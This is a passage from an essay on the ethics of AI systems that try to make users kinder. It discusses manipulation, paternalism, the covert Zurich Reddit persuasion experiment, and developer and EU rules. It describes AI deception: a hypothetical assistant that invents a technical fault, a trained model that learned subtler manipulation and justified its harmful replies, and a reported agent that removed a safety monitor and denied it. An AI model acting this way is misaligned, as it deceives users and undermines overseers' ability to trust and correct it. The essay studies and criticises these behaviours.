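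The harm criterion is the least useful one for judging an assistant whose goal is to make people kinder. On one definition the paper discusses, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. A developer who thinks kinder people are better off will conclude that the assistant has harmed nobody. Applying the criterion therefore requires deciding which values are better, which was already in dispute.

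Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use this definition to separate systematic patterns from accidents, without claiming that the system is conscious. They suggest that one sign of intent would be a system adapting its behaviour to keep its influence on a person.

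A developer could test the kindness assistant this way by giving it simulated users who ignore guilt but respond to flattery. If it switched to flattery, it would seem to be pursuing the effect on users. If it kept inducing guilt, it might only be repeating a habit, perhaps one copied from manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on. But a process that looks like planning could still have produced that habit. When Williams and colleagues filtered out their booking model's lies, further training produced subtler ways to discourage travel. In such a case, training does the adapting, and the finished model may just do what worked during training.

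Someone may be at fault for manipulation even if the model had no plan to manipulate. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without intending to mislead them, if they aim to get others to do what they want and are reckless about how. A company that tells a system to make users kinder, without specifying or checking its methods, fits that description well.

### Three things "we meant well" could mean

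A company accused of manipulating its users into being kinder would probably reply that it meant well. This could mean that the company didn't manipulate anyone, that the manipulation was justified, or that the manipulation was wrong but excusable.

The claim that there was no manipulation is the weakest. Most accounts define manipulation by its method, and a guilt trip uses the same method whether it benefits a malaria charity or a swindler. Klenk's account does depend on an aim, but the relevant aim is to reveal reasons, not to do good.

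Justification is more plausible, because few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an FBI interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would approve. On one view, manipulation is "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but here the lives saved outweigh that reason. The interrogator should still have used honest questions if they would have worked. On another view, manipulation is presumed wrong, but in some situations, such as a footballer's feint, nothing is wrong with it. Baron combines the two views. The practical difference for the kindness assistant is that only the first view always requires the company to look for an honest method first.

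To excuse someone is to accept that the act was wrong but hold that the person deserves less blame for it. Young children who sulk to get their way have this sort of excuse. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman who gives neglectful relatives extravagant presents to make them feel guilty, without being conscious of that purpose. She may be excused too. A company that has spent months designing and testing an assistant rarely has such an excuse.

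Manipulation with a kind motive is most defensible when a small lie prevents great cruelty. Suppose a father tells his AI assistant to send his teenage son a message saying that he wishes the boy had never been born. The assistant falsely reports a fault and says that nothing can be sent for an hour. By then the father has calmed down and is horrified by the draft. Only someone with very strict moral views would insist that the assistant should have sent the message.

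Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are pervasive in human life and often benign, especially in romance, and that they usually leave people to make their own choices. Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, since much of it just eases awkwardness between people. Massimo Renzo objects even to manipulating people towards goals they already have. He argues that the manipulator aims at their happiness but doesn't treat them as free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

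I find no need to settle that dispute to see why the father's case doesn't justify a kindness goal.

 

The assistant could have told the truth instead, by saying that it wouldn't send the message for an hour and explaining why. The lie also changed only what the father did that evening, whereas an AI with a kindness goal aims to change what people care about.

A policy of such lies also looks much worse than a single one, because the assistant can't know which messages would do serious damage. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 angry messages would, and that the assistant recognises 90% of those but also misjudges 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 angry messages, it would lie to stop

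100 × 0.9 = 90 damaging messages and 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 harmless ones.

That is about 55 needless lies for each useful one. An openly announced delay would be needless just as often, but users could object to it. Once people learned that the assistant invents technical faults for their own good, they would have reason to doubt its reports of real ones.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView had a respectable motive but used obvious trickery. It ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The researchers invented lives for the AI accounts and used a second AI to search the posting histories of the people those accounts replied to. The second AI tried to infer each person's age, race, gender, location and politics to make the replies more effective, according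 to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The university told Research Live that the wider project was meant to investigate whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions about values (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but considered the topic important enough to justify breaking it.

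Members of the forum had invited people to change their minds, so they knew others would try to persuade them, but they didn't know who was arguing. The trickery account fits this case well, because someone who says "I am a black man" in an argument about Black Lives Matter is offering personal experience as evidence, and here that experience didn't exist.

The researchers' defence is therefore best understood as a claim that what they did was justified, which depends partly on whether they had an honest alternative. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed. The researchers could also have run a study like Hackenburg and colleagues', in which all participants gave informed consent but weren't told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Neither method shows how people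 react when they don't know they are in a study, so the Zurich researchers had a real scientific reason for secrecy. But almost anyone who wants to study people covertly could give the same reason.

Checking each comment for harm also missed part of the problem, since a harmless comment can still deceive its reader. The university's first response missed this too. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that study participants are providing a service, so researchers have to inform them of even low risks. The comments may also have damaged the forum itself. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether it could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

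The moderators filed a complaint. They asked for disciplinary action and a public apology, and for the study not to be published, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers then apologised for the distress and decided not to publish. The university announced stricter reviews, and said its ethics committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so the researchers, not the university, were responsible for it.

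Good faith may reduce the researchers' blame, but they can't easily claim ignorance. When the committee reviewed the plan in April 2024, it called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and they ran the study without following it.

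## Whether people may be made better without their consent

Suppose the company removes every trick from its kindness assistant, so that it no longer lies or induces guilt and relies on accurate reasons and fair questions. The assistant still tries to change Dana's character whenever it can, and Dana still hasn't agreed to that. The people who gain most when Dana becomes gentler are Dana's colleagues, so this often isn't paternalism, although many people would object to it on that ground.

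### Whose good the improvement serves

An act is paternalistic only if it is meant to benefit the person it interferes with. Gerald Dworkin's entry on paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of showing people pictures of starving infants to get them to donate to Oxfam. This isn't paternalistic, since the donations help somebody else.

The company could have any of these reasons for softening Dana:

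- Dana's life will go better, perhaps because blunt people lose friends. This is welfare paternalism.
- Dana will have a better character, for Dana's own sake. This is moral paternalism. Some moral paternalists think a better character makes a person's life go better, while others would improve the character even if the life went no better.
- Dana's colleagues will suffer less. This is improvement for the sake of third parties.

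Some people have openly supported moral paternalism. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* opens with a remark by General Hershey, who ran the US military draft, that "a fellow should be compelled to become better". Hershey didn't want to let people decide for themselves whether to become more honest.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic opposing view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, is never a sufficient reason. This "harm principle" rules out both kinds of paternalism when they use compulsion, but it doesn't clearly rule out making Dana kinder for the sake of Dana's colleagues.

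However, the harm principle would allow the assistant to block a threat, but it gives little support to reshaping Dana's character so that harsh reviews become rarer. Mill wouldn't punish anyone just for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, because that creates a definite risk to others. Dana's bluntness is more like being drunk at home, since it might hurt someone one day, whereas a message threatening a colleague would do so now. *Moral Paternalism* (Conly, 2018) also points out that Mill allowed interference mainly to protect interests that people have a right to, and nobody has a right to a gentle review.

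The principle also restricts only compulsion, which for Mill included heavy social pressure. He thought people could advise and urge one another, and even press advice on those who didn't want it, as long as the listener made the final decision. Mill might therefore have allowed an assistant to lecture Dana openly about kindness.

The main objections to improving people therefore apply differently to each aim:

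| Objection | Welfare paternalism | Moral paternalism | For the sake of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's own good is that person's business | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| People should be the authors of their values | Applies if the improver changes values and not just habits | Applies | Applies |
| The improver may be wrong | Applies strongly | Applies strongly | Applies less when the harm is obvious |
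| Society needs people to try different ways of living | Applies | Applies | Applies unless the way of living harms others |
| People should reach virtue by their own effort | Barely applies | Applies strongly | Barely applies, since victims benefit either way |

### The case against improving people uninvited

Followers of Kant object that paternalists treat a person as a mere means to that person's own good, when they should respect the person as someone who sets their own ends. If the company softens Dana for the sake of the office rather than for Dana's own good, it uses Dana as a means to other people's good, which is arguably worse.

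*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how an AI system can make a user's decision for them without saying anything false. The system presents one option as the caring one, recommends it warmly and repeats it gently until it feels like the user's own idea. Mill thought that people whose desires aren't their own have no more character than a steam engine.

The problem with this objection is that nobody invents their values from nothing. Dana's bluntness may have come from a blunt grandmother. If values had to have no outside source, nobody would be the author of their own values. A more reasonable requirement is that people can examine and revise their values, wherever they came from. Dana can do this when an argument changes one of those values, but it is much harder when the change comes from an influence Dana hasn't noticed.

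Mill's argument from fallibility is weaker when the aim is to make someone kinder. He thought the public usually judges badly when it interferes in someone's private life, because it knows so little about that life. But he expected majorities to be right more often than wrong about duties to others, because there people only have to judge their own interests. Dana's colleagues know whether the reviews hurt, while an AI developer has to guess what they would say.

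Mill's own record is also a warning, because he wrote the best-known defence of liberty and still misjudged who was capable of improving through free discussion. He exempted what he called "backward states of society" from his principle, and considered despotism legitimate there if it aimed to improve the people and succeeded.

People who share an improver's aims are unlikely to notice such mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum in which Americans on the left mostly supported nudges when the examples served a liberal agenda and opposed them when the examples served a conservative one. People on the right did the opposite. A team that values kindness will probably judge its own methods too leniently.

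Mill also valued what he called "experiments of living". A custom may rest on too little experience, or suit most people but not everyone, and the only way to find out is for some people to live differently. For example, an office with a few blunt reviewers may catch mistakes that an office where everyone is gentle misses. If an AI assistant has made everyone gentler, nobody can compare the two. Mill allowed such experiments only if they didn't injure others, so his argument doesn't defend cruelty.

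Finally, Mill compared moral powers to muscles, which grow only with use. Conly replies that someone who signs up for a monthly donation to charity no longer has to make an effort each month, but hardly anyone would think less of them for that. She seems right that effort isn't the measure of virtue, but the donor, unlike Dana, chose the arrangement.

### The case for going ahead

The strongest reason to interfere with people's values is the duty to prevent cruelty. Suppose a man asks the assistant to help him write messages that humiliate his wife. His right to form his own values doesn't include a right to harm her. The assistant should refuse, and it could tell him why. Someone who defends changing him without his consent will say that he'll write the messages himself, so his wife won't be safe until he changes.

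Societies sometimes accept this reasoning. Courts can order violent offenders to attend programmes meant to change how they treat their partners. But a court first has to establish what the offender did, the order is public, and the offender can appeal. Secretly putting every married man through the programme because some husbands are violent would be very different. The duty to prevent cruelty therefore justifies stopping cruel acts, and sometimes open efforts to change people who have committed them, but not a general goal of improving people's values that also covers Dana.

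The philosopher Sarah Conly defends interference on other grounds. In *Against Autonomy*, she argues that people reason so badly about how to reach their own goals that governments should sometimes stop them from acting on their decisions, for example by banning cigarettes. In *Moral Paternalism*, she extends this argument to moral goals. A picture of one starving child moves people more than statistics about millions, and stressing how many people a disaster affects can even make them give less. Drivers who deplore global warming still buy cars with poor mileage. Conly argues that if the government may help people be as healthy as they want to be, it may also help them be as good as they want to be.

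Conly suggests that a government could require people above a certain income to give a percentage to charities of their choice. The usual justification would be that the poor need the money more, which sets one person's interests against another's. She argues that if the giver already wants to help, both sides get what they want, so interference is easier to justify. A law can also solve coordination problems. Someone who cares about the climate may do nothing because one person's sacrifice makes no difference, but may be glad to act if everyone has to.

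This argument applies only if people already hold the value and rank it above whatever they would give up. Conly says interfering on paternalist grounds would be unjustified if someone cares more about their own comfort than about others. Her argument could therefore support reminding a forgetful donor, but not changing Dana, who is content to be blunt.

It also has a practical weakness. A charity law takes the same percentage from people who rank generosity highly and people who don't, and Conly admits that no law can fit everyone. An assistant could fit individuals much better, because it could ask them what they want. But if it asks and they agree, it no longer needs a justification for acting without consent.

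Libertarian paternalism, the view behind nudging, avoids force. One nudge comes close to moral improvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which researchers hung a painting of eyes above an office coffee machine, and workers paid for their coffee more often. Most of those questioned hadn't noticed the painting or hadn't connected it with paying. The painting took away nobody's options, and it is hard to feel outraged about it. But there is no sign that it changed what people valued, only what they did at the machine.

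Dworkin distinguishes nudges by how much people know about them. Students in a cafeteria can see that the salad is at eye level without knowing that someone put it there to make them eat more of it. The purpose of warnings on cigarette packets is obvious. An organisation could go further and explain why it expects a nudge to work. In a study of end-of-life care, a default option remained just as effective when patients knew that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work. At least for defaults, then, the fear that a nudge will stop working may be a poor reason to keep it secret.

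The philosopher Joseph Raz went further than the nudgers. He argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that governments may promote good ways of life and needn't treat all of them as equal. In his view autonomy is valuable when people use it to choose among worthwhile options, so the state should help to provide those options. But Raz objected to manipulation as well as coercion, because both subject one person's will to another's. His view would support public money for volunteering, or an assistant that tells users where they could volunteer, but not secretly making them want to volunteer.

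*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at several AI companies and universities, proposes something similar for AI. It argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It says users and communities should decide what flourishing means, and contrasts "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Dana's case depends on two questions the paper leaves open, which are when a system may resist what a user says they want and who has the standing to define flourishing.

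Laukkonen and colleagues also want to measure whether users grow, for example by tracking shifts from impulsive to reflective desires. This could be useful for checking a finished system. But if developers trained a system on the measure, they would be rewarding it for changing people, which has all the problems of a kindness score.

### Parents, schools, religions and public campaigns

The best reply to all these objections is that other people shape everyone's values, and hardly anyone thinks this is wrong in itself. Parents teach children to share. Schools teach tolerance, religions teach charity, and governments run campaigns against drink-driving. A defender of the kindness assistant can fairly ask why software should be different. Here is a rough comparison with one widely used assistant that has a hidden kindness goal:

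| | Openness | Other influences | Ability to leave | Accountability | Knowledge of the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Mostly open | Relatives, friends, school | Very low for children | Mostly informal | Very detailed |
| Schools | Published curriculum | Many teachers, home | Low for children | Inspectors, parents, elections | Moderate |
| Religions | Open about their aims | Other faiths, secular life | From easy to very costly | Varies widely | Detailed in small congregations |
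| Public campaigns | Usually open | Press, opponents | Easy to ignore | Elections, press | Slight |
| The assistant | Hidden | Rival assistants, other people | Easy, unless users rely on it | Weak, since users can't complain about what they don't know | Detailed, for millions of people |

In every column except openness, at least one institution that people accept does about as badly as the assistant, or worse. Parents usually know more about their children than any software does, and a child can't leave home the way Dana can close the app. A remote village with a single church may once have offered less variety than today's market for assistants. Even in openness the assistant differs only in degree, because parents tell white lies and few churchgoers know how their leaders choose the readings.

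Some of these comparisons lose their force because they concern children, who have to be raised by someone and can't yet judge for themselves. Mill accepted that society has great power over the young, and argued that this was a reason to leave adults alone, since society had already had its chance to shape them.

Besides being secretive, the assistant is unusual in combining reach with knowledge. The people running a public campaign reach millions but know almost nothing about each of them, while a mother knows her son very well but raises only a few children. The assistant could reach as many people as a campaign and know much of what a mother would know about each. Turner (2024) argues in *Paternalism at a Distance* that distance gives the state an advantage over individuals who act paternalistically, and that governments should remain "faceless" enough to keep it while reassuring people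 that officials don't consider themselves better than those they govern. A speed limit, for example, isn't a judgment of Dana's driving in particular. An assistant that reads Dana's emails and tries to correct Dana's faults lacks that distance, and the company behind it doesn't love Dana as a parent would.

The company could make the comparison more favourable by announcing the goal, since the assistant would then be more like a church, which at least openly tries to make people better. But openness doesn't fully solve the problem. Teng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even when the researchers had warned them about the bias.

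Mill saw a similar problem in schools. He wanted the state to require education but feared that a single system of state schools would make people alike, so he accepted such schools only as one competing experiment among many. He wanted examinations on religion and politics to test whether students knew who held an opinion and on what grounds, without requiring them to agree with it. An assistant could follow the same rule by, for example, explaining why Stoics and Confucians disagree about family duty without tracking which side the user takes.

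### One mistake, repeated with everyone

Suppose 1,000 teachers each teach 30 pupils about kindness, and 5% of the teachers wrongly believe that a kind person always forgives, even a violent partner. They will mislead 50 × 30 = 1,500 of the 30,000 pupils. Now suppose one AI model teaches all 30,000, with a 5% chance of having the same false belief. The expected number of misled pupils is the same:

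0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500.

But with the model, either nobody learns the mistake or everybody does. This is worse even if the same number of people learn it on average, because people correct one another. If a woman goes back to a violent husband because a teacher convinced her that kindness requires it, her friends can tell her it doesn't, since most of them had other teachers. If they all learned from the same mistaken model, they may praise her for going back.

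One advantage of a single model is that its developer can correct it for everyone at once, whereas somebody would have to persuade the 50 teachers one by one. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue similarly in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove if all firms use one algorithm. However, someone still has to notice the mistake, and the developer has to agree that it is one.

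Teachers aren't fully independent either, since they share a culture. The effect of this is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, to how readily people should forgive, and that each adviser typically misses it by 10 points. If the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ, the average of n advisers typically misses by

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The average of 1,000 teachers misses by only 0.3 points if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by 4.5 points if shared culture makes their errors correlated (ρ = 0.2). This correlation removes much of the benefit of having many teachers, though the error is still less than half that of a single model.

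Using several AI models may help less than using several human advisers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. According to the formula, three advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 would miss by 9.2 points on average, compared with 6.8 points for a correlation of 0.2.

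Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated with each other.

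Law and forecasting have right answers, though, so findings about them may not apply to moral advice. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found little agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models all think alike and concluded that the published evidence doesn't establish it, although 80.5% of the metaphors for time that it collected from 15 models compared time to a river. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) warns, however, that models may consistently amplify some values and suppress others. Rival assistants might therefore give people varied moral advice, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

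Hedden and Raghavan give a mathematical version of Mill's argument for experiments in living. In their model, people choose one after another between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record avoids it, and nobody discovers the mistake. When people belong to separate groups with separate records, the groups are less likely to all have the same bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record fails to identify the better option more often than separate records do.

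They still conclude that relying on one algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. A single system can combine the knowledge of many, and in their simulations it often did better than separate systems. In hiring, firms can't all employ the same person, so they have to try other candidates. People's different tastes also produce unplanned experiments.

These reassurances are weaker for values. Everyone can adopt the same idea of kindness at once, so nothing forces people to try another. And an AI with the goal of making people kinder would try to reduce the differences between people that would keep the experiments going.

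### If no assistant can be neutral

A defender of the goal could also argue that a developer might as well choose a good influence if every assistant influences people's values anyway, as the experiments with supposedly neutral "thinking partners" suggest. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree with that premise in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that even a moderate position is a position and that saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is stronger.

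But neutrality can mean several things. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) notes that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, and thought only neutrality of effect was certainly impossible. A school can't avoid affecting which ways of life its pupils find attractive, but it can avoid trying to convert them. Likewise, an assistant will inevitably have some effect on Dana's values, but nobody has to give it the goal of changing them.

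A company can't ignore effects just because it didn't intend them. Suppose tests show that an assistant shifts users' priorities 0.4 points towards personal ambition and away from concern for others. The company should try to bring that figure down to zero. Shifting users 0.4 points the other way would be a different project, because the company would have to claim that it knows better priorities than theirs. To justify aiming for zero, it only has to say that it doesn't want to change people's priorities uninvited. Zero is hard to measure, because nobody knows exactly what users would have valued without the assistant, but the company can still aim for it.

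Fisher and colleagues borrow Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and suggest ways to approach it, such as presenting several reasonable views, labelling a biased answer as biased, or having systems with different leanings. Each has drawbacks. Presenting several views can overwhelm a reader, and treating them equally can make a bad view look respectable. A father who asks whether to beat his son doesn't need a balanced debate. An assistant that tells him not to isn't neutral, but it can give its reasons openly, and the son's safety is a strong one.

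Dworkin raises a puzzle about the cafeteria that also applies to AI systems meant to improve people's values. Students eat as much salad when the manager puts it at eye level by accident as when the manager does so on purpose, so it isn't obvious that their choices are any freer when the placement is accidental. One difference is that a manager who did it on purpose had a reason, which students can ask for and object to, but only if they know that someone arranged the food.

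## What AI developers' rules and the law say about influencing people's values

A company that wanted to sell a kindness assistant would probably build it on a model from a large developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The company would then have to follow that developer's rules as well as the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long description of how their models should treat people. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a procedure for deciding when a model has become dangerously good at manipulation. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation.

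### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic trains Claude partly with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026. The document sets few fixed rules and mostly explains how Claude should weigh competing considerations, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It also says that Claude might not always behave as described.

Anthropic's rules for Claude are fairly strict about manipulation. Claude may change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses. An assistant built on Claude to make users kinder could therefore encourage a user to donate by telling the true story of a mother who lost a child to malaria, if her case was typical, but it could not tell the user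 that a decent person wouldn't need to think about donating.

Claude can also check itself by asking whether it would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. If it wouldn't be, something has probably gone wrong. This check can catch techniques that nobody thought to list. But Claude could be comfortable disclosing an influence and still not disclose it, so Dana might never hear about it. A model that had learned to regard guilt as good for people might also be comfortable disclosing that it used guilt. One of the models that Williams and colleagues trained justified its harmful replies in much this way.

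Some of Anthropic's aims involve improving people. Askell and colleagues want Claude to help people be smarter and saner by their own lights, and they hope AI can help civilisation become wiser and more compassionate. The hope for more compassion, taken alone, is close to a value-improvement goal. The phrase "by their own lights" sets a limit, because it leaves Dana to decide whether bluntness is a fault. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". In their example, if a user says their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

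Such aims would become an outcome goal only if Anthropic graded Claude on how compassionate its users became.

Under the constitution, Claude should also respect reasonable product decisions by companies that build on Claude, without asking for a justification, and respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. These two duties conflict if a company instructs Claude to make Dana kinder. Companies may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests, and this company would reply that kindness is in Dana's interest. The norm against manipulation therefore protects Dana better, because it applies whether or not the company is right about Dana's interests. It wouldn't clearly stop Claude from honestly bringing up kindness at every opportunity, although Dana could fairly call that paternalistic.

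### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's rules once contained something close to a goal of improving people's values. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in the first version of the spec, from 2024. One was "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate", and the next was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A model can follow both if encouraging kindness just means being kind to a user and declining to write abuse, but not if it means getting the user to care more about kindness.

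Under a later version of the Model Spec, which OpenAI summarised in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should avoid steering users with an agenda and should help them make their own best decisions. This rule is better because an assistant can change a user's mind without pursuing an agenda, for example by correcting a false belief about a charity.

OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It reasons that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people. The same objection applies to a developer who decides what "kind" means for everyone.

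On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Strengthening these abilities is also a kind of improvement, but OpenAI presents it as a way for the model to behave, not as a change in users to be scored.

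*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage from the spec that closely fits the kindness assistant. In the passage's example, a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". Under this rule, the assistant could ask Dana how a colleague will take a harsh review, but it couldn't quietly soften the review because it thinks a wiser Dana would want that.

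Mowshowitz regrets that the same update removed material about kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI had treated as guidance on style. He is right that kindness is more than a style. But an assistant can treat Dana well without trying to make Dana a kinder person, so removing the material doesn't make it harder for the assistant to leave Dana's values alone.

How well these rules protect Dana depends on who gives the model its instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Objectivity is a default that a developer can override with an explicit instruction, so a company could tell the model to argue for kindness whenever the subject comes up.

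In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This covers all deployments, including products that other companies build, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI left it unchanged in 2026. OpenAI also promises people transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other companies to do the same but doesn't require it. Under these commitments, a company could therefore hide its kindness instruction from users as long as its methods weren't manipulative.

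OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before OpenAI updated the Spec, it said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. It added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the concern is that someone could misuse a powerful model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

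The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April 2026 and works roughly like this:

1. Google DeepMind defines a "critical capability level", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.
2. Before it first releases a new frontier model, it runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to that level.
3. It sets an alert threshold, designed to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
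4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company analyses the risk and plans a response, which may include safety training, monitoring and stronger security.
5. If a model reaches the critical level, the company may release it only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

In making that last judgement, Google DeepMind may consider whether rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. The 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, though it has none for manipulation.

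The kindness assistant would mostly fall outside this framework. Google DeepMind defines misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm, but the company behind the assistant means well. The manipulation level also concerns large-scale harm. The framework's separate part on misalignment has levels for stealth, awareness of the model's own situation, and AI research. Neither part clearly covers a model that learned on its own to induce guilt because training rewarded it.

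Changing beliefs a great deal, as Gemini 3 Pro did in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, isn't enough to reach the threshold either. The threshold also requires high stakes and severe harm.

Google DeepMind told Axios in 2025 that it had developed new manipulation tests with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) then published a study in March that measured how well a model's manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily the model manipulates (propensity). Researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a baseline without AI, an AI with "explicit steering" or an AI with "non-explicit steering". Afterwards they measured attitudes again, tested behaviour and debriefed everyone.

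For the kindness assistant, the propensity to manipulate matters more than the ability, because its developer wouldn't ask for manipulation. A model that manipulates well but rarely does so unasked is dangerous mainly when someone wants to manipulate people with it, while one that manipulates readily could do it for a well-meaning company too. The non-explicit steering condition is probably the closest to an assistant that has an aim but no instructions about how to pursue it.

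Google DeepMind still describes its manipulation level as exploratory. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement overall but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Unlike the developers' documents, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has the force of law. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out.

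In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Purpose or effect.** Its objective or its effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
- **Impaired decision.** It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
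- **Significant harm.** This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

Suppose the kindness assistant makes a user feel guilty every night until the user lends money to a brother. This technique is manipulative on most accounts. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the user can perceive every message, so the Act would probably have missed this case if the European Parliament had not pressed for broader wording. The word "purposefully" seems to require an intention to manipulate, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without one. This matters because training can produce guilt trips that nobody intended.

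Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the wording "with the objective, or the effect", so either is enough. Wanting only to make people kinder would not exempt the company. But the system has to distort behaviour, so this condition would not be met if the assistant changed the user's values but the user did nothing differently.

The loan is clearly a decision, and constant guilt makes it harder to think through. A slower approach would be harder to challenge. Suppose the assistant spends a year making the user care more about family, and the user then lends the money calmly, knowing all the facts about the brother's finances. The user's ability to decide may look unimpaired, even though the assistant shaped the values behind the decision. A regulator would also have to show that the user would have refused without the assistant's influence, which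 means estimating the inaction baseline for that person.

The harm requirement is the most likely reason the ban would not cover the kindness assistant. If the user lends the brother 200 euros and can easily spare the money, nobody suffers significant harm. But a user who lends their life savings and loses them, or who goes back to a violent partner because the assistant praised forgiveness, does suffer significant harm.

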